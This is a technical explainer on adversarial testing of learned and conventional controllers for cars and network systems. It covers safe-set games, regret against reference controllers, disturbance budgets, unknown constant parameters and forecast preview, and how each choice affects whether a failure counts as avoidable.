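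## How can a test tell a bad controller from an impossible situation?

A car is travelling at 20 m/s when a slower one cuts in 10 metres ahead at 5 m/s. If the faster car can brake at no more than 6.5 m/s² and has no room to swerve, it needs a gap of about 17 metres to match the other's speed without hitting it, so it crashes whatever its controller does. A tester whose admissible set includes this manoeuvre can make every controller fail, so the crash doesn't show that the one under test is bad. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, use a similar cut-in to argue that "do not crash" is too easy to violate to be a useful test by itself. A tester could set a minimum distance for cut-ins, but would have to guess what it should be.

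The same question arises for the car in the wind, which eight gusts of strength 1 push out of its lane. If the steering can move the car by up to 1 per step, a controller that steers towards the middle as hard as possible cancels every gust and keeps the car in the lane forever, so the learned controller is at fault. If the steering can move the car by at most 0.8, a constant push of strength 1 moves the car outward by at least 0.2 per step under any controller, and the car eventually leaves the lane. Falsification finds a failure in both cases and doesn't distinguish them.

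### A game without the tested controller

To separate the two cases, replace π(x) with a free choice of action u from a set U, which contains everything the actuators can do. At each step the controller picks u, and the disturbance then picks w. Let S₀ be all states outside the failure region, and define

S_{k+1} = { x ∈ S_k : some u ∈ U gives f(x, u, w) ∈ S_k for every w ∈ W(x) }.

S_k is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for k steps under every admissible disturbance. The states in every S_k form the maximal robust controlled invariant set, R. Under mild conditions, a single controller can keep the system in R forever.

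Yang and Ozay also describe the game from the other side, which they call the dual game. With D₀ as the failure region,

D_{k+1} = D_k ∪ { x : for every u ∈ U, some w ∈ W(x) gives f(x, u, w) ∈ D_k }.

From any state in D_k, the disturbance can force a failure within k steps against any controller. The union D of these sets is the winning set of the dual game. If a state is outside S_k, no u works for every w. Every u is then defeated by some w, so the state lies in D_k.

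Neither recursion contains π. The recursion for D_k has "for every u" where the one for the backward sets B_k of a known controller uses π(x), so D_k always lies inside B_k. In states that are in B_k but not in D_k, the tested controller can fail within k steps, but a better controller could avoid failure over those steps.

When gusts and steering are both limited to 1, the dual recursion adds no positions, and R is the whole lane. If steering is limited to 0.8 instead, D_k grows inwards by 0.2 per step until D₁₇ contains every position. Starting from the middle, the best possible controller is therefore certain to last 16 steps, while the learned one may last only 7. The learned controller's failure at step 8 is avoidable, but no controller is guaranteed to survive 17 steps.

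The order of moves made no difference for a fixed deterministic controller, but it does here. Chou and colleagues compute a dual game in which the disturbance has to commit first:

P_{k+1} = { x : some w ∈ W(x) gives f(x, u, w) ∈ P_k for every u ∈ U }.

With steering up to 0.8, the wind needs 21 steps from the middle instead of 17. If the wind is already committed to pushing right, the controller can steer left at full strength from the first step. If the wind moves second, it can respond to a left steer with a gust from the right, so the controller does best not to steer and to lose a full unit. Some states can therefore lie in D_k but not in P_k. If the controller is deterministic, the tester can query its action before choosing the gust, and so can use the larger set D_k.

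The set R also shows when the controller made its mistake. Every state in R has an action that keeps the system in R, so a run that starts there and ends in failure must include a step where the controller didn't choose such an action, possibly long before the crash. When the steering limit is 1, the car in the wind is still in R at step 7, at position 3.95. The controller steers by 0.79, when 0.95 would have been just enough to keep the car in R.

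### Starting at the edge of the safe set

Chou and colleagues turned this game into a test. They reasoned that the hardest survivable starting conditions lie on the boundary of R, so they sampled there by fixing all state variables but one and solving for the last. This took little computation because their computed sets were unions of flat-sided shapes. Until a run entered the dual game's winning set, a heuristic chose the disturbance. It enclosed the safe states in the smallest possible ellipsoid and pushed the state as far outwards as it could. Once the run had entered the winning set, the dual strategy chose the disturbance.

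In the cruise control tests, the disturbance was the acceleration of the car ahead, and the controller had to stay at least 4 metres and 1.7 seconds behind. The tests covered nine conventional controllers. Under the dual-game disturbances, seven broke the rule from every boundary start, including a predictive controller that planned two steps ahead. Predictive controllers that planned 8 and 20 steps ahead broke it from only 15% of the starts. A much simpler disturbance, in which the car ahead braked as hard as allowed, was at least as effective, making those two controllers break the rule from 23% and 29% of the starts. The dual-game strategy therefore added little here. The computed set R was more useful because it showed that each of these failures was avoidable.

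If the car ahead slowed down, a start well inside R could be harder than one on its boundary, because the controller first accelerated towards its target speed and then closed in on the slow car.

For lane keeping, the disturbance was the road's curvature. The table gives the share of boundary starts from which the car left its lane. The middle column gives the results for a simple rule that bends the road according to which way the car is drifting.

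| Controller | Straight road | Simple rule | Ellipsoid and dual game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive, 2 steps ahead | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Predictive, 5 steps ahead | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| Predictive, 20 steps ahead | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Comma AI, original | 1.4% | 26.4% | 100% |
| Comma AI, modified | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The three predictive controllers look equally good on a straight road, but their performance differs on curved roads. The starting conditions rule out an impossible task as the explanation for poor performance.

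Comma AI is an open-source driving package from a start-up of the same name. Its cruise control never crashed in these tests, but it broke the distance rules in 44% to 56% of the boundary starts. The two lane-keeping versions differ in one equation that Chou and colleagues changed in the software's internal vehicle model to suit their simulator. They warn that results from their simplified car may not reflect how the package performs on a real road.

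They also ran S-TaLiRo, a general search tool for failures, on the cruise control task. It found a failure of Comma AI in 68% of its searches, but the failing run started inside the computed safe set in only 51% of searches. The other failures, a quarter of the total, started outside the set and may have been unavoidable. They may also have been avoidable, because the computed set can be smaller than the true R.

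### Failures caused by sensor error

Yang and Ozay call a failure generic if it starts in D, the set of states from which no controller can guarantee safety, and controller-specific if it starts outside D. They search for controller-specific failures in systems with sensor errors, where the controller acts on a reading y instead of the true state x.

Sensor error complicates the idea of an avoidable failure, as a system with six states shows. State 6 is the failure, and state 5 leads to it whatever the controller does. Only the action "blue" avoids these two states from state 3, and only "red" avoids them from state 4. With exact sensors, D, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, contains only 5 and 6. But the sensor may not distinguish 3 from 4. A controller that starts in one of them and picks blue fails if the state is 4, and one that picks red fails if it is 3, so a controller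 can avoid either failure but not both.

State 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 to state 4, so a controller that starts in state 1 or 2 and remembers which one can choose correctly. Without memory it cannot, and retraining it would only move the failure from one state to the other.

Yang and Ozay's algorithm works backwards from D. At each step it looks for a reading y at which every action could be wrong, meaning that for each u, some true state consistent with y and some admissible disturbance lead into the set found so far. It queries the controller only at such a reading. The controller's answer determines which of the true states consistent with y are dangerous, and these form the next set. Each step takes one successful query, so the size of the neural network hardly matters. The search can miss failures, but those it finds are genuine in the model.

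In one experiment, the system drifted towards an obstacle and had to pass it on the left or the right. The algorithm found a failure for each of four controllers, one of them a neural network, in under 25 seconds. S-TaLiRo found a failure for one of the four in 10,000 iterations, although it faced a harder problem because it doesn't use a model. The failures occurred near the line where the controller switches from going left to going right. Sensor errors repeatedly placed the system on the wrong side of this line, so the controller kept changing direction until it was too late to avoid the obstacle. A neural network that used camera images to steer a simulated car past a parked truck failed in much the same way. Yang and Ozay note that a memoryless controller generally must have such a switching line.

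In another test, two identical cars approached a junction. Each had a predictive controller and estimated its own position more accurately than the other car's. Dozens of random simulations produced no collision, but the algorithm found sensor errors that led each controller to act as if its car had priority, so both cars accelerated and collided. The algorithm also found failures that began in the required starting region in 11 of 18 randomly generated problems with predictive controllers. Random disturbances from the same 11 starting states caused only 4 failures in 110 runs.

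If a test starts outside D, a controller with exact sensors could have kept the system safe, but it's possible that no controller could have done so with the sensors the system has.

### Avoidable regret

All of this requires a model of the controlled system. Data networks rarely come with one, so Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, compare the tested controller with others under identical conditions. A scenario e is a sequence of conditions, such as bandwidth and packet loss at each step, from a set that the operator considers realistic. Let J(π; e) be the expected total reward of controller π in that scenario. Its regret is

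G(e) = max over π′ ∈ Π of J(π′; e) − J(π; e),

where Π is a class of reference controllers. During a complete outage every controller scores badly, so the regret is small. A search for high regret therefore passes over outages, where a search for low reward would stop.

The idea comes from research on training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) estimates regret as the difference in payoff between two agents in the same environment. Rewarding an adversary for regret encourages it to build tasks that are difficult but solvable. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that an adversary rewarded only for the agent's poor performance has an incentive to build impossible tasks.

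Finding the best reference for every scenario is usually too hard, so Hè and colleagues use an approximate one that falls short of it by at most δ(e). The measured regret Ĝ(e) is then never above G(e) and at most δ(e) below it. Let e* be the scenario with the highest true regret, and suppose that the search returns a scenario ẽ whose measured regret is within ε of the highest possible. Then

G(ẽ) ≥ Ĝ(ẽ) ≥ Ĝ(e*) − ε ≥ G(e*) − δ(e*) − ε.

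The scenario found is therefore within ε + δ(e*) of the worst one. The error ε comes from the search, and δ(e*) comes from the reference, which only needs to be good at e*. But a learned adversary does the search, and Hè and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem guarantees it will achieve a given ε. If neither error is known, the tester has only a lower bound on the worst regret.

The tests covered three learned controllers. Sage decides how fast a computer sends data, Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, and Park assigns jobs to servers. In the scenarios the testing method found, Sage performed on average 63.8% worse than the best of three standard methods, compared with 1.7% on ordinary traffic and 40.7% in scenarios from a random search. Park's gap was 43.5%, compared with 0.3% on ordinary workloads. Pensieve's gap was about seven times as large as the gap random search found.

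The comparison also shows what the controller did wrong. On a fast link that occasionally lost packets, Sage slowed down sharply after each loss and achieved 94% less throughput than the standard method BBR. Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. Hè and colleagues used such differences to write simple rules that correct the controller in risky states. These rules removed 79% to 85% of the gap at the first attempt. After three rounds of searching and correcting, the average gap they found for Sage was 3.8%.

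### Two meanings of "avoidable"

If a start is in R, a single controller can survive every admissible disturbance without knowing it in advance. High regret shows only that some reference did better in one scenario, and the tester picks that reference after seeing the scenario. In the earlier example, u and w are each −1 or +1, and the loss is |u + w|. An adversary that moves second can always force a loss of 2 by choosing w = u. The fixed action u = −w would have had a loss of 0 against that same w, so the controller's regret is 2 even though no controller could have avoided the loss.

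This affects the results for Pensieve, whose reference uses the bandwidth for several upcoming segments to choose the best video quality for all of them at once. Part of the gap between Pensieve and the reference therefore comes from foresight that no real controller has. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with cars in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They call an attack avoidable if the attacked car can keep to its original course for a reaction delay and still find a path without a collision. Their program uses the attacker's later movements to compute this path, so they also check whether a fixed braking response, which doesn't use that information, would prevent the collision.

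The two-player game can also excuse too much. With steering up to 0.8 and gusts up to 1, every position lies in D, so the game without a time limit excuses every failure. But comparing controllers in the same wind can still reveal a fault. Under eight full-strength gusts to the right, a controller that always steers as hard as it can towards the middle would still be in the lane, at 2.4, when the learned controller leaves it.

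### Weak references and wrong models

If the reference fails too, the regret is zero, and an avoidable failure looks unavoidable. A weak reference therefore hides faults, but the faults it reveals are real as long as it has no unfair knowledge. The reference need not be better overall than the controller being tested. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) searched a simulated football game for situations that a strong learned player handled badly, and a nominally weaker player did better in about 90% of them. Using several references with different strengths is safer than using one, since only one has to succeed to show that a failure was avoidable.

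Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety, because one disastrous moment can have little effect on the total reward. For an adaptive control problem, *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves that regret can grow arbitrarily slowly while the largest deviation has no bound. The controller with the smallest worst-case deviation can have regret that grows in proportion to time.

The two-player game needs no reference, but it depends on the model. If the model allows steering up to 1 and the real car manages only 0.8, the computed R is the whole lane, and the tester blames controllers for failures that no controller could prevent. If the model understates the steering, the tester excuses bad controllers. Yang and Ozay deal with model error by accepting a failing disturbance only if it causes a failure for every model error within stated bounds, so that the failure also happens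 in the real system. To show that a failure was avoidable, the tester must instead compute R with the adversary choosing the model error.

These sets also take a lot of computation to find. Yang and Ozay's more precise implementation handles up to four state variables, and the less precise one has handled ten. For larger systems, researchers have tried to learn the safe region. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) estimates it from recorded drives and trains an adversary to keep the tested car inside it. The recordings cover several driving algorithms, because a single one would reveal only part of the region. At simulated junctions, the collision rate was 37.5% with an unrestricted adversary and 5% with *FREA*'s. But the proportion of situations classed as infeasible fell only from 35.6% to 31.1%, and the learned region changed with the training settings because there was little data.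 A collision that starts inside a learned region is weaker evidence against a controller than one that starts inside a computed R.

A simpler check needs much less computation and uses only the last two seconds before a collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts the collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in that time, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance plus 1.5 metres. At 20 m/s and an assumed deceleration of 6.5 m/s², the car needs about 32 metres of clear road. The check ignores how other vehicles might move into the free space, and *Teach-to-Crash* presents it as weak evidence that does not replace reachability analysis.

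## When does the set demand too much?

Eight full-strength gusts in a row push the car out of its lane. If steering can move the car by up to 1 per step, a better controller would have kept it in the lane, so the learned controller is at fault. An engineer might still object that real wind never produces such a sequence. The admissible set can correctly contain every gust that occurs and still allow combinations of gusts that never occur.

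### How unlikely is the failing sequence?

Suppose that the gusts are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. The position after eight steps is

x(8) = w(7) + 0.8w(6) + 0.8²w(5) + … + 0.8⁷w(0),

which equals 4.161 if every gust is 1. Let s_i = 1 − w(7 − i) be the amount by which a gust falls short of full strength. The car is past 4 on the right if

s₀ + 0.8s₁ + … + 0.8⁷s₇ < 0.161.

The shortfalls that satisfy this condition fill a small corner of an eight-dimensional cube with sides of length 2. The corner extends 0.161/0.8^i along axis i, and its volume is the product of these eight lengths divided by 8!, or about 5.8 × 10⁻⁹. The cube's volume is 2⁸ = 256, so the probability of landing in the corner is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Exits on the left are equally likely, so about one run in 22 billion in a sampled test would end in an exit on either side.

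That figure is for one short run from the middle of the lane. A long drive gives many more opportunities for the wind to push the car out of its lane, sometimes when the car is already off-centre. A saddlepoint approximation, a standard method for estimating the tails of sums, puts the car outside its lane in about three steps out of 100 million. At fifty steps a second, that is one step in about eight days of driving. A manufacturer with thousands of cars could not ignore that rate.

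The figure also depends heavily on the gusts being independent from one step to the next. If the simulator draws one gust strength at the start and keeps it for the whole run, the car leaves its lane within eight steps whenever that strength exceeds 0.961 in either direction. This happens in 3.9% of runs, nearly a billion times as often as with independent gusts, although the strength at any single step is still uniform on [−1, 1]. The verdict "unsafe" is therefore right for a steady wind, and also for an opponent who would deliberately choose the failing sequence.

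### What a probabilistic set leaves out

Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a probabilistic model can shrink the reachable set in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*. Their disturbance is the sum of Gaussian noise and a bounded part that may take any value in a zonotope. They cut off the noise so that the remaining set contains a disturbance with probability 1 − δ, then compute the reachable set as usual. In a linear system with two state variables, the resulting set after four steps was two to three times smaller than the worst-case set. The gap widened as the Gaussian share of the disturbance grew.

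Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the worst-case method needs an artificial limit. Modares and colleagues set it so high that a disturbance would exceed it with probability 10⁻⁹. A worst-case analysis with the smaller set would look just as tight, but disturbances would fall outside that set in 0.037% of steps. At that rate, about 4% of runs with 100 steps and 31% of runs with 1,000 steps contain at least one such disturbance.

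The probabilistic guarantee also weakens with time. The sets contain the state for k steps with probability at least 1 − (k + 1)δ, a bound that falls to zero at k = 999 when δ = 0.001. In a test on a small car-like robot, the sets contained 98.2% of the states in a run not used to build them, against a target of 99%.

Cutting off the noise removes rare disturbances, but the recursion still allows rare sequences in which every disturbance pushes in the same direction. In a million simulated runs, the state never left the computed sets. For the car, discarding the strongest 0.1% of gusts only lowers the bound from 1 to 0.999, and the position after eight steps can still reach 4.157. To exclude the failing sequence, the model has to limit how the gusts combine.

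### Giving the wind a budget

One way to do this is to limit the total effort of the wind. Suppose that each gust still satisfies |w| ≤ 1, but the sum of all the w² may not exceed 4, enough for four gusts of full strength. This is an energy constraint, so the remaining budget b has to become part of the state. It starts at b(0) = 4 and follows

b(t+1) = b(t) − w(t)².

If the state is the pair (x, b), the admissible set is W(x, b) = {w : |w| ≤ 1 and w² ≤ b}. This is still a set-valued adversary, and the results about reachable and invariant sets apply unchanged.

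With this budget, the car never gets further than 3.33 from the middle. To see why, start from

(0.8x + w)² ≤ x² + w²/0.36,

which holds because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. Multiplying by 0.36 shows that 0.36x² grows by at most w² in each step. The budget falls by exactly w², so 0.36x² + b never increases. It starts at 4 and b is never negative, so |x| ≤ √(4/0.36) = 3.33 at every step, however long the run.

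The worst wind also changes. It now starts gently, grows by a quarter at each step and finishes with two full gusts, which takes the car close to 3.31. Four full gusts at the start use up the budget and take the car only to 2.95.

By the same calculation, no wind can push the car past 4 with a total effort below 0.36 × 16 = 5.76. A weaker controller that leaves 0.9 of the deviation at each step can fail with an effort just above 0.19 × 16 = 3.04. Both controllers fail against unlimited gusts of strength 1, but with a budget of 4 the wind can push only the weaker controller's car out of the lane, which takes seven steps.

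*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) describes a robot safety filter that measures safety by this least effort, defined as the smallest total disturbance that makes a fixed fallback controller fail. A robot driving away from a nearby obstacle scores well because a disturbance would have to turn it around first, whereas a measure based on distance would rate it as nearly unsafe. The filter lets another controller drive the robot as long as the least effort exceeds the budget, and otherwise switches to the fallback.

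In one simulation, a robot had to cross a crowd of five faster-moving agents, any of which might briefly swerve towards it. Filters that assumed a limit on the disturbance at each instant gave too little protection when the limit was small and kept the robot from making progress when it was large. The filter based on total effort offered a better trade-off between protection and progress than any of the instantaneous limits tried. The test suited this filter, because a limit on total effort is a good description of disturbances that are strong but brief. The filter's guarantee also requires knowing the exact least effort a successful attack needs, while the experiments used an estimate from a learned adversary, which may have missed an attack that needs less.

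### How large should the budget be?

A budget of 4 is reasonable for a single brief disturbance but far too small for a whole drive. Independent uniform gusts use up a third of a unit per step on average, so they would exhaust the budget in about 12 steps, or a quarter of a second, and the model would allow no gusts after that.

The tester can let the budget refill by a fixed amount r per step, up to its original 4. A steady wind of strength √r can then continue indefinitely. With r = 0.25, a breeze of 0.5 moves the car almost to 2.5 without reducing the budget. Five full gusts, which each use a net 0.75 of the budget, then push the car to about 4.18, so allowing for an ordinary breeze reverses the verdict.

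For runs of fixed length, the tester can also use the method in *Finite Horizon Backward Reachability Analysis and Control Synthesis for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018), in which a function of time limits how much of the total energy the disturbance can have used by each moment. The method can combine this with a limit on the disturbance at every instant, as in the car example.

A budget based on a statistical argument can exclude ordinary cases along with improbable ones if the argument is about a different sum from the one the budget limits. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) considers S uncertain numbers, each of which may deviate by up to τ, and limits the sum of their absolute deviations to √S·τ. It cites the central limit theorem, according to which the sum of S independent deviations typically grows like √S. But positive and negative deviations cancel in that sum, so it grows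 more slowly than the sum of absolute deviations. For 100 independent deviations drawn uniformly from [−τ, τ], the absolute deviations add up to about 50τ, five times the limit of 10τ.

### Unknown but constant

A vehicle's mass may be unknown, but it rarely changes from one step to the next. If the tester puts the mass in W(x) along with the gusts, the adversary can make the vehicle heavy when it needs to brake and light when a gust hits it.

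In *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, Dimitar Ho calculates exactly how much this freedom matters for the system

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0 and |w(t)| ≤ 1.

The controller may choose any action u and knows only that a lies in [−Δ, Δ]. If a can change at every step, the adversary sets it to Δ or −Δ, whichever makes a·x(t) push in the same direction as u(t), and adds a gust in that direction. The next deviation is at least Δ|x(t)| + 1 whatever the controller does. For Δ = 2, the deviations are at least 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The worst deviation is infinite for every Δ ≥ 1.

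If a is unknown but constant, the best controller keeps the deviation within 1 + Δ, for every Δ, because it can estimate a from the system's motion. After each step, the controller can compute a·x(t) + w(t) = x(t+1) − u(t), which determines a to within 1/|x(t)|, so the estimate is more precise when the adversary pushes the state further. The best controller records the interval of values of a that fit all observations so far and acts as if a were at the midpoint.

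In the worst case for Δ = 2, the first gust moves the state from 0 to 1. This gives no information about a, because a was multiplied by zero. The interval is still [−2, 2] and its midpoint is 0, so the controller does nothing. With a = 2 and another gust of 1, the state jumps to 3 = 1 + Δ. Only a = 2 could have produced that jump, so a is now known exactly and the controller can cancel its effect. From then on, the state stays within 1 of zero.

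The adversary gains nothing by holding back. With no second gust, the state goes to 2 and the controller learns that a lies in [1, 2]. It then estimates a as 1.5, which is wrong by at most 0.5, so the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Ho proves that no other way of spreading the attack over time produces a deviation above 1 + Δ.

No controller can do better than 1 + Δ, because the first two steps of the attack work against every controller. Many do worse; for example, one that always acts on an endpoint of the interval instead of its midpoint can reach at least 4Δ − 1.

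| Assumption about a, for Δ = 2 | Controller | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| may change at every step | any | unlimited |
| constant | uses the midpoint | 3 |
| constant | uses an endpoint | at least 7 |

A test that lets a change at every step fails every controller here, so it can't tell a good one from a bad one.

### An adversary that decides late

To test a controller against a constant a, a tester could fix a value, search for the worst gusts, and repeat this for many values. Ho's proofs suggest an adversary that doesn't commit to a value until it has to. It works in four steps:

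1. Start with the whole interval [−Δ, Δ].
2. At each step, pick a next state that some value in the interval could produce with an admissible gust.
3. Remove all values that could not have produced it.
4. At the end, pick any remaining value of a and calculate the gusts w(t) = x(t+1) − a·x(t) − u(t) that go with it.

Deciding late gives the adversary no unfair advantage. Every gust calculated this way is admissible, because step 3 has removed the values that would make it inadmissible. A deterministic controller also sees the same states in a replay with this constant a, so it takes the same actions and fails in the same way.

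For example, let Δ = 2 for the endpoint controller, and suppose the first gust has moved the state to 1. If the controller assumes a = 2, it applies u = −2. The adversary moves the state to −3, which is possible for any a between −2 and 0. If the controller next assumes a = 0, the adversary settles on a = −2 and the state goes to 7. If it assumes a = −2, the adversary settles on a = 0 and the state goes to −7. A tester who fixed a in advance would have to guess which endpoint the controller would pick.

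For reachability analysis, the tester can add a to the state with the rule a(t+1) = a(t), so that the adversary chooses only the gusts. Whether it is justified to hold a constant depends on the parameter. A payload may shift in flight, and road friction changes when a car drives onto ice. A test with constant friction would not reveal that a controller has learned the grip of dry asphalt and is slow to detect ice. Marquis and colleagues' aircraft test let the aerodynamic coefficients change but limited how fast they could do so.

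### One set for every source of error

Combining several sources of error into one set also loses information. Lutter and colleagues note that a single adversary with a large admissible set could cover errors in the state, action, observation and model parameters. They keep the four separate because one large set would lose the structure of the errors and make the controller too cautious.

The car with a faulty sensor shows what gets lost. With gusts up to 0.6 and sensor errors up to 1, it stays in its lane if the controller removes a fifth of the deviation it observes. If the controller removes a fraction k instead, the car moves according to

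x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t) + w(t) − k·v(t).

The sensor error v affects the car only through the steering, so its effect grows with k. To use one bound for every k up to 1, a tester has to allow a push of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The controller with k = 0.2 fails against that push, although it is safe, while the one with k = 0.5 passes, since 1.6/0.5 = 3.2. The merged set therefore favours controllers that steer hard, because it tests gentle ones as if sensor errors affected them fully, when they barely react to those errors.

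Lutter and colleagues found a similar effect in training. They trained controllers to swing up and balance a pendulum, with and without adversaries. The controllers trained with adversaries reacted more strongly to small deviations. On a physical cart with a pendulum, this raised the success rate from 73% to 100%. On a second machine, with the pendulum on a rotating arm, both kinds of controller always succeeded, but the one trained with adversaries chattered while balancing because its strong actions arrived slightly late. Its average reward was −278, compared with −82 for the one trained without them.

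When Lutter and colleagues made the adversaries stronger, one version of the training produced controllers that did nothing. The adversary would have stopped them from completing the task anyway, and the training penalized every action. Another version, which sampled states from the whole range instead of only those the controller visited, still learned the task against equally strong adversaries. The first version had never discovered the actions that work. A controller that learns to do nothing is therefore weak evidence that the set is too large. Lutter and colleagues say that the set needs manual tuning and suggest learning its size from data instead.

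### Disturbances the controller can see coming

A controller with a camera or a map can prepare for the disturbance caused by the road's curvature, just as a driver can see a bend before reaching it. A test in which the road bends without warning doesn't account for this ability.

A test can even penalise a controller for using an accurate forecast. Suppose the car in the wind gets an exact forecast ŵ of the next gust and has enough steering to cancel it. Its next position is 0.8x + w − ŵ, which equals 0.8x because the forecast is right. But if the tester lets the adversary choose w independently of ŵ, a forecast of −1 can be followed by a gust of +1. The controller then faces a disturbance of up to 2 and leaves its lane after three steps, while a controller that ignores the forecast lasts eight. If forecasts have an error of up to ε, the appropriate set is [ŵ − ε, ŵ + ε], and the car stays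 in its lane for every ε up to 0.8.

*On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2021) studies a controller that knows the next p disturbances exactly. The paper adds these disturbances to the state as a queue. At each step, the first one acts on the system, the others move up, and the adversary adds a new one at the end. The adversary can still choose any sequence, but must reveal each disturbance p steps ahead.

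They applied this to a car at 30 m/s that has to stay within 0.9 metres of the middle of its lane, with the road's curvature as the disturbance. With a preview of the next five curvature values, they found more combinations of starting state and upcoming road from which a controller can stay in the lane forever. In a simulation from one of these combinations, a controller that used the preview stayed in its lane, while one restricted to actions that are safe without preview left it at the second step.

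Preview doesn't always help against the worst disturbance. Consider x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + d(t), where |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5. Without preview, a controller can guarantee safety only from |x| ≤ 0.5. If it knows the next disturbance d₁, the safe starting states are those with |x + d₁/2| ≤ 0.75, by Liu and Ozay's formula. The state x = 0.9 is then safe if d₁ = −0.5 but not if d₁ = +0.5. The states that are safe for every d₁ are still those with |x| ≤ 0.5. In this system, preview only identifies when a state outside that range is safe because the next disturbance happens to help.

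Preview helps more when actions take time to have an effect. Liu and Ozay study a chain of ten variables, each of which must stay within 1, where an action takes ten steps to reach the far end. Their condition allows disturbances of at most 0.1 per variable without preview and 0.22 with a preview of six steps. A longer preview does not raise the limit further.

### The price of extra state variables

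The budget, the constant parameter and the preview all call for the same remedy. The tester adds whatever links the disturbances over time to the state, and the adversary again chooses from a set that depends only on the current state. (Merged sources of error need separate components with separate bounds instead.)

Grand-Clément proves a similar result for robust MDPs in which all transition probabilities are mixtures of a few shared factors. Changing one factor affects many states at once, so the set is not rectangular. This dependence arises only because the model has no states for the factors. Adding them gives an equivalent model in which the adversary's choices are independent.

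The extra variables can require a lot of computation. A budget or a constant parameter adds one variable, but a preview of p steps adds p for each disturbance. The lane-keeping model grows from four variables to nine. On a grid with 100 points per variable, that means 10¹⁸ points instead of 10⁸. Liu and Ozay avoided a full calculation by starting from the set that is safe without preview and enlarging it over ten iterations. Every state they added is safe, but the result may omit other safe states.

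They also give a way to decide whether a longer preview is worth computing. If the disturbance were chosen to help the controller, the safe set would be at least as large as with any preview. When the set already computed is close to this upper limit, a longer preview can't enlarge it much.

A budget doesn't always need its own variable. If the controller is fixed, the tester can compute the least effort that leads to failure from each state x. A state is safe for every budget below that number, so one calculation in the original variables covers all budgets. In simulation-based searches, the extra variables add almost no computation, since the program only records a few more numbers. The search may still become harder because it must find sequences that obey the limits.

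### Trimming the set until the controller passes

Each of these refinements removes disturbance sequences and adds none, so it can only make the test easier. A tester who keeps refining after every failure will eventually reach a set that the controller passes. With a small enough budget, even the weaker controller that leaves 0.9 of the deviation stays in its lane.

A refinement is legitimate if it is supported by evidence that doesn't come from the controller's failures. Wind records can show how long strong gusts last, and weighing the vehicle before and after a run can show whether its mass changed. If the tester adds a restriction only after a failure, the report should include the verdict without the restriction and the failing sequence it removed. Readers who know that the car fails under eight full gusts, but is certain to stay in its lane if the wind's total effort is below 5.76,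 can judge whether their road is sheltered enough.

The tester can also work backwards, from the allowed outputs to the disturbances. *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets* (2023) does this for linear systems, computing a disturbance set that keeps the outputs within their allowed range while using as much of that range as possible. For the car and its lane, this gives the familiar bound of 0.8, which is how much disturbance the controller can tolerate, not how strong the wind actually gets.
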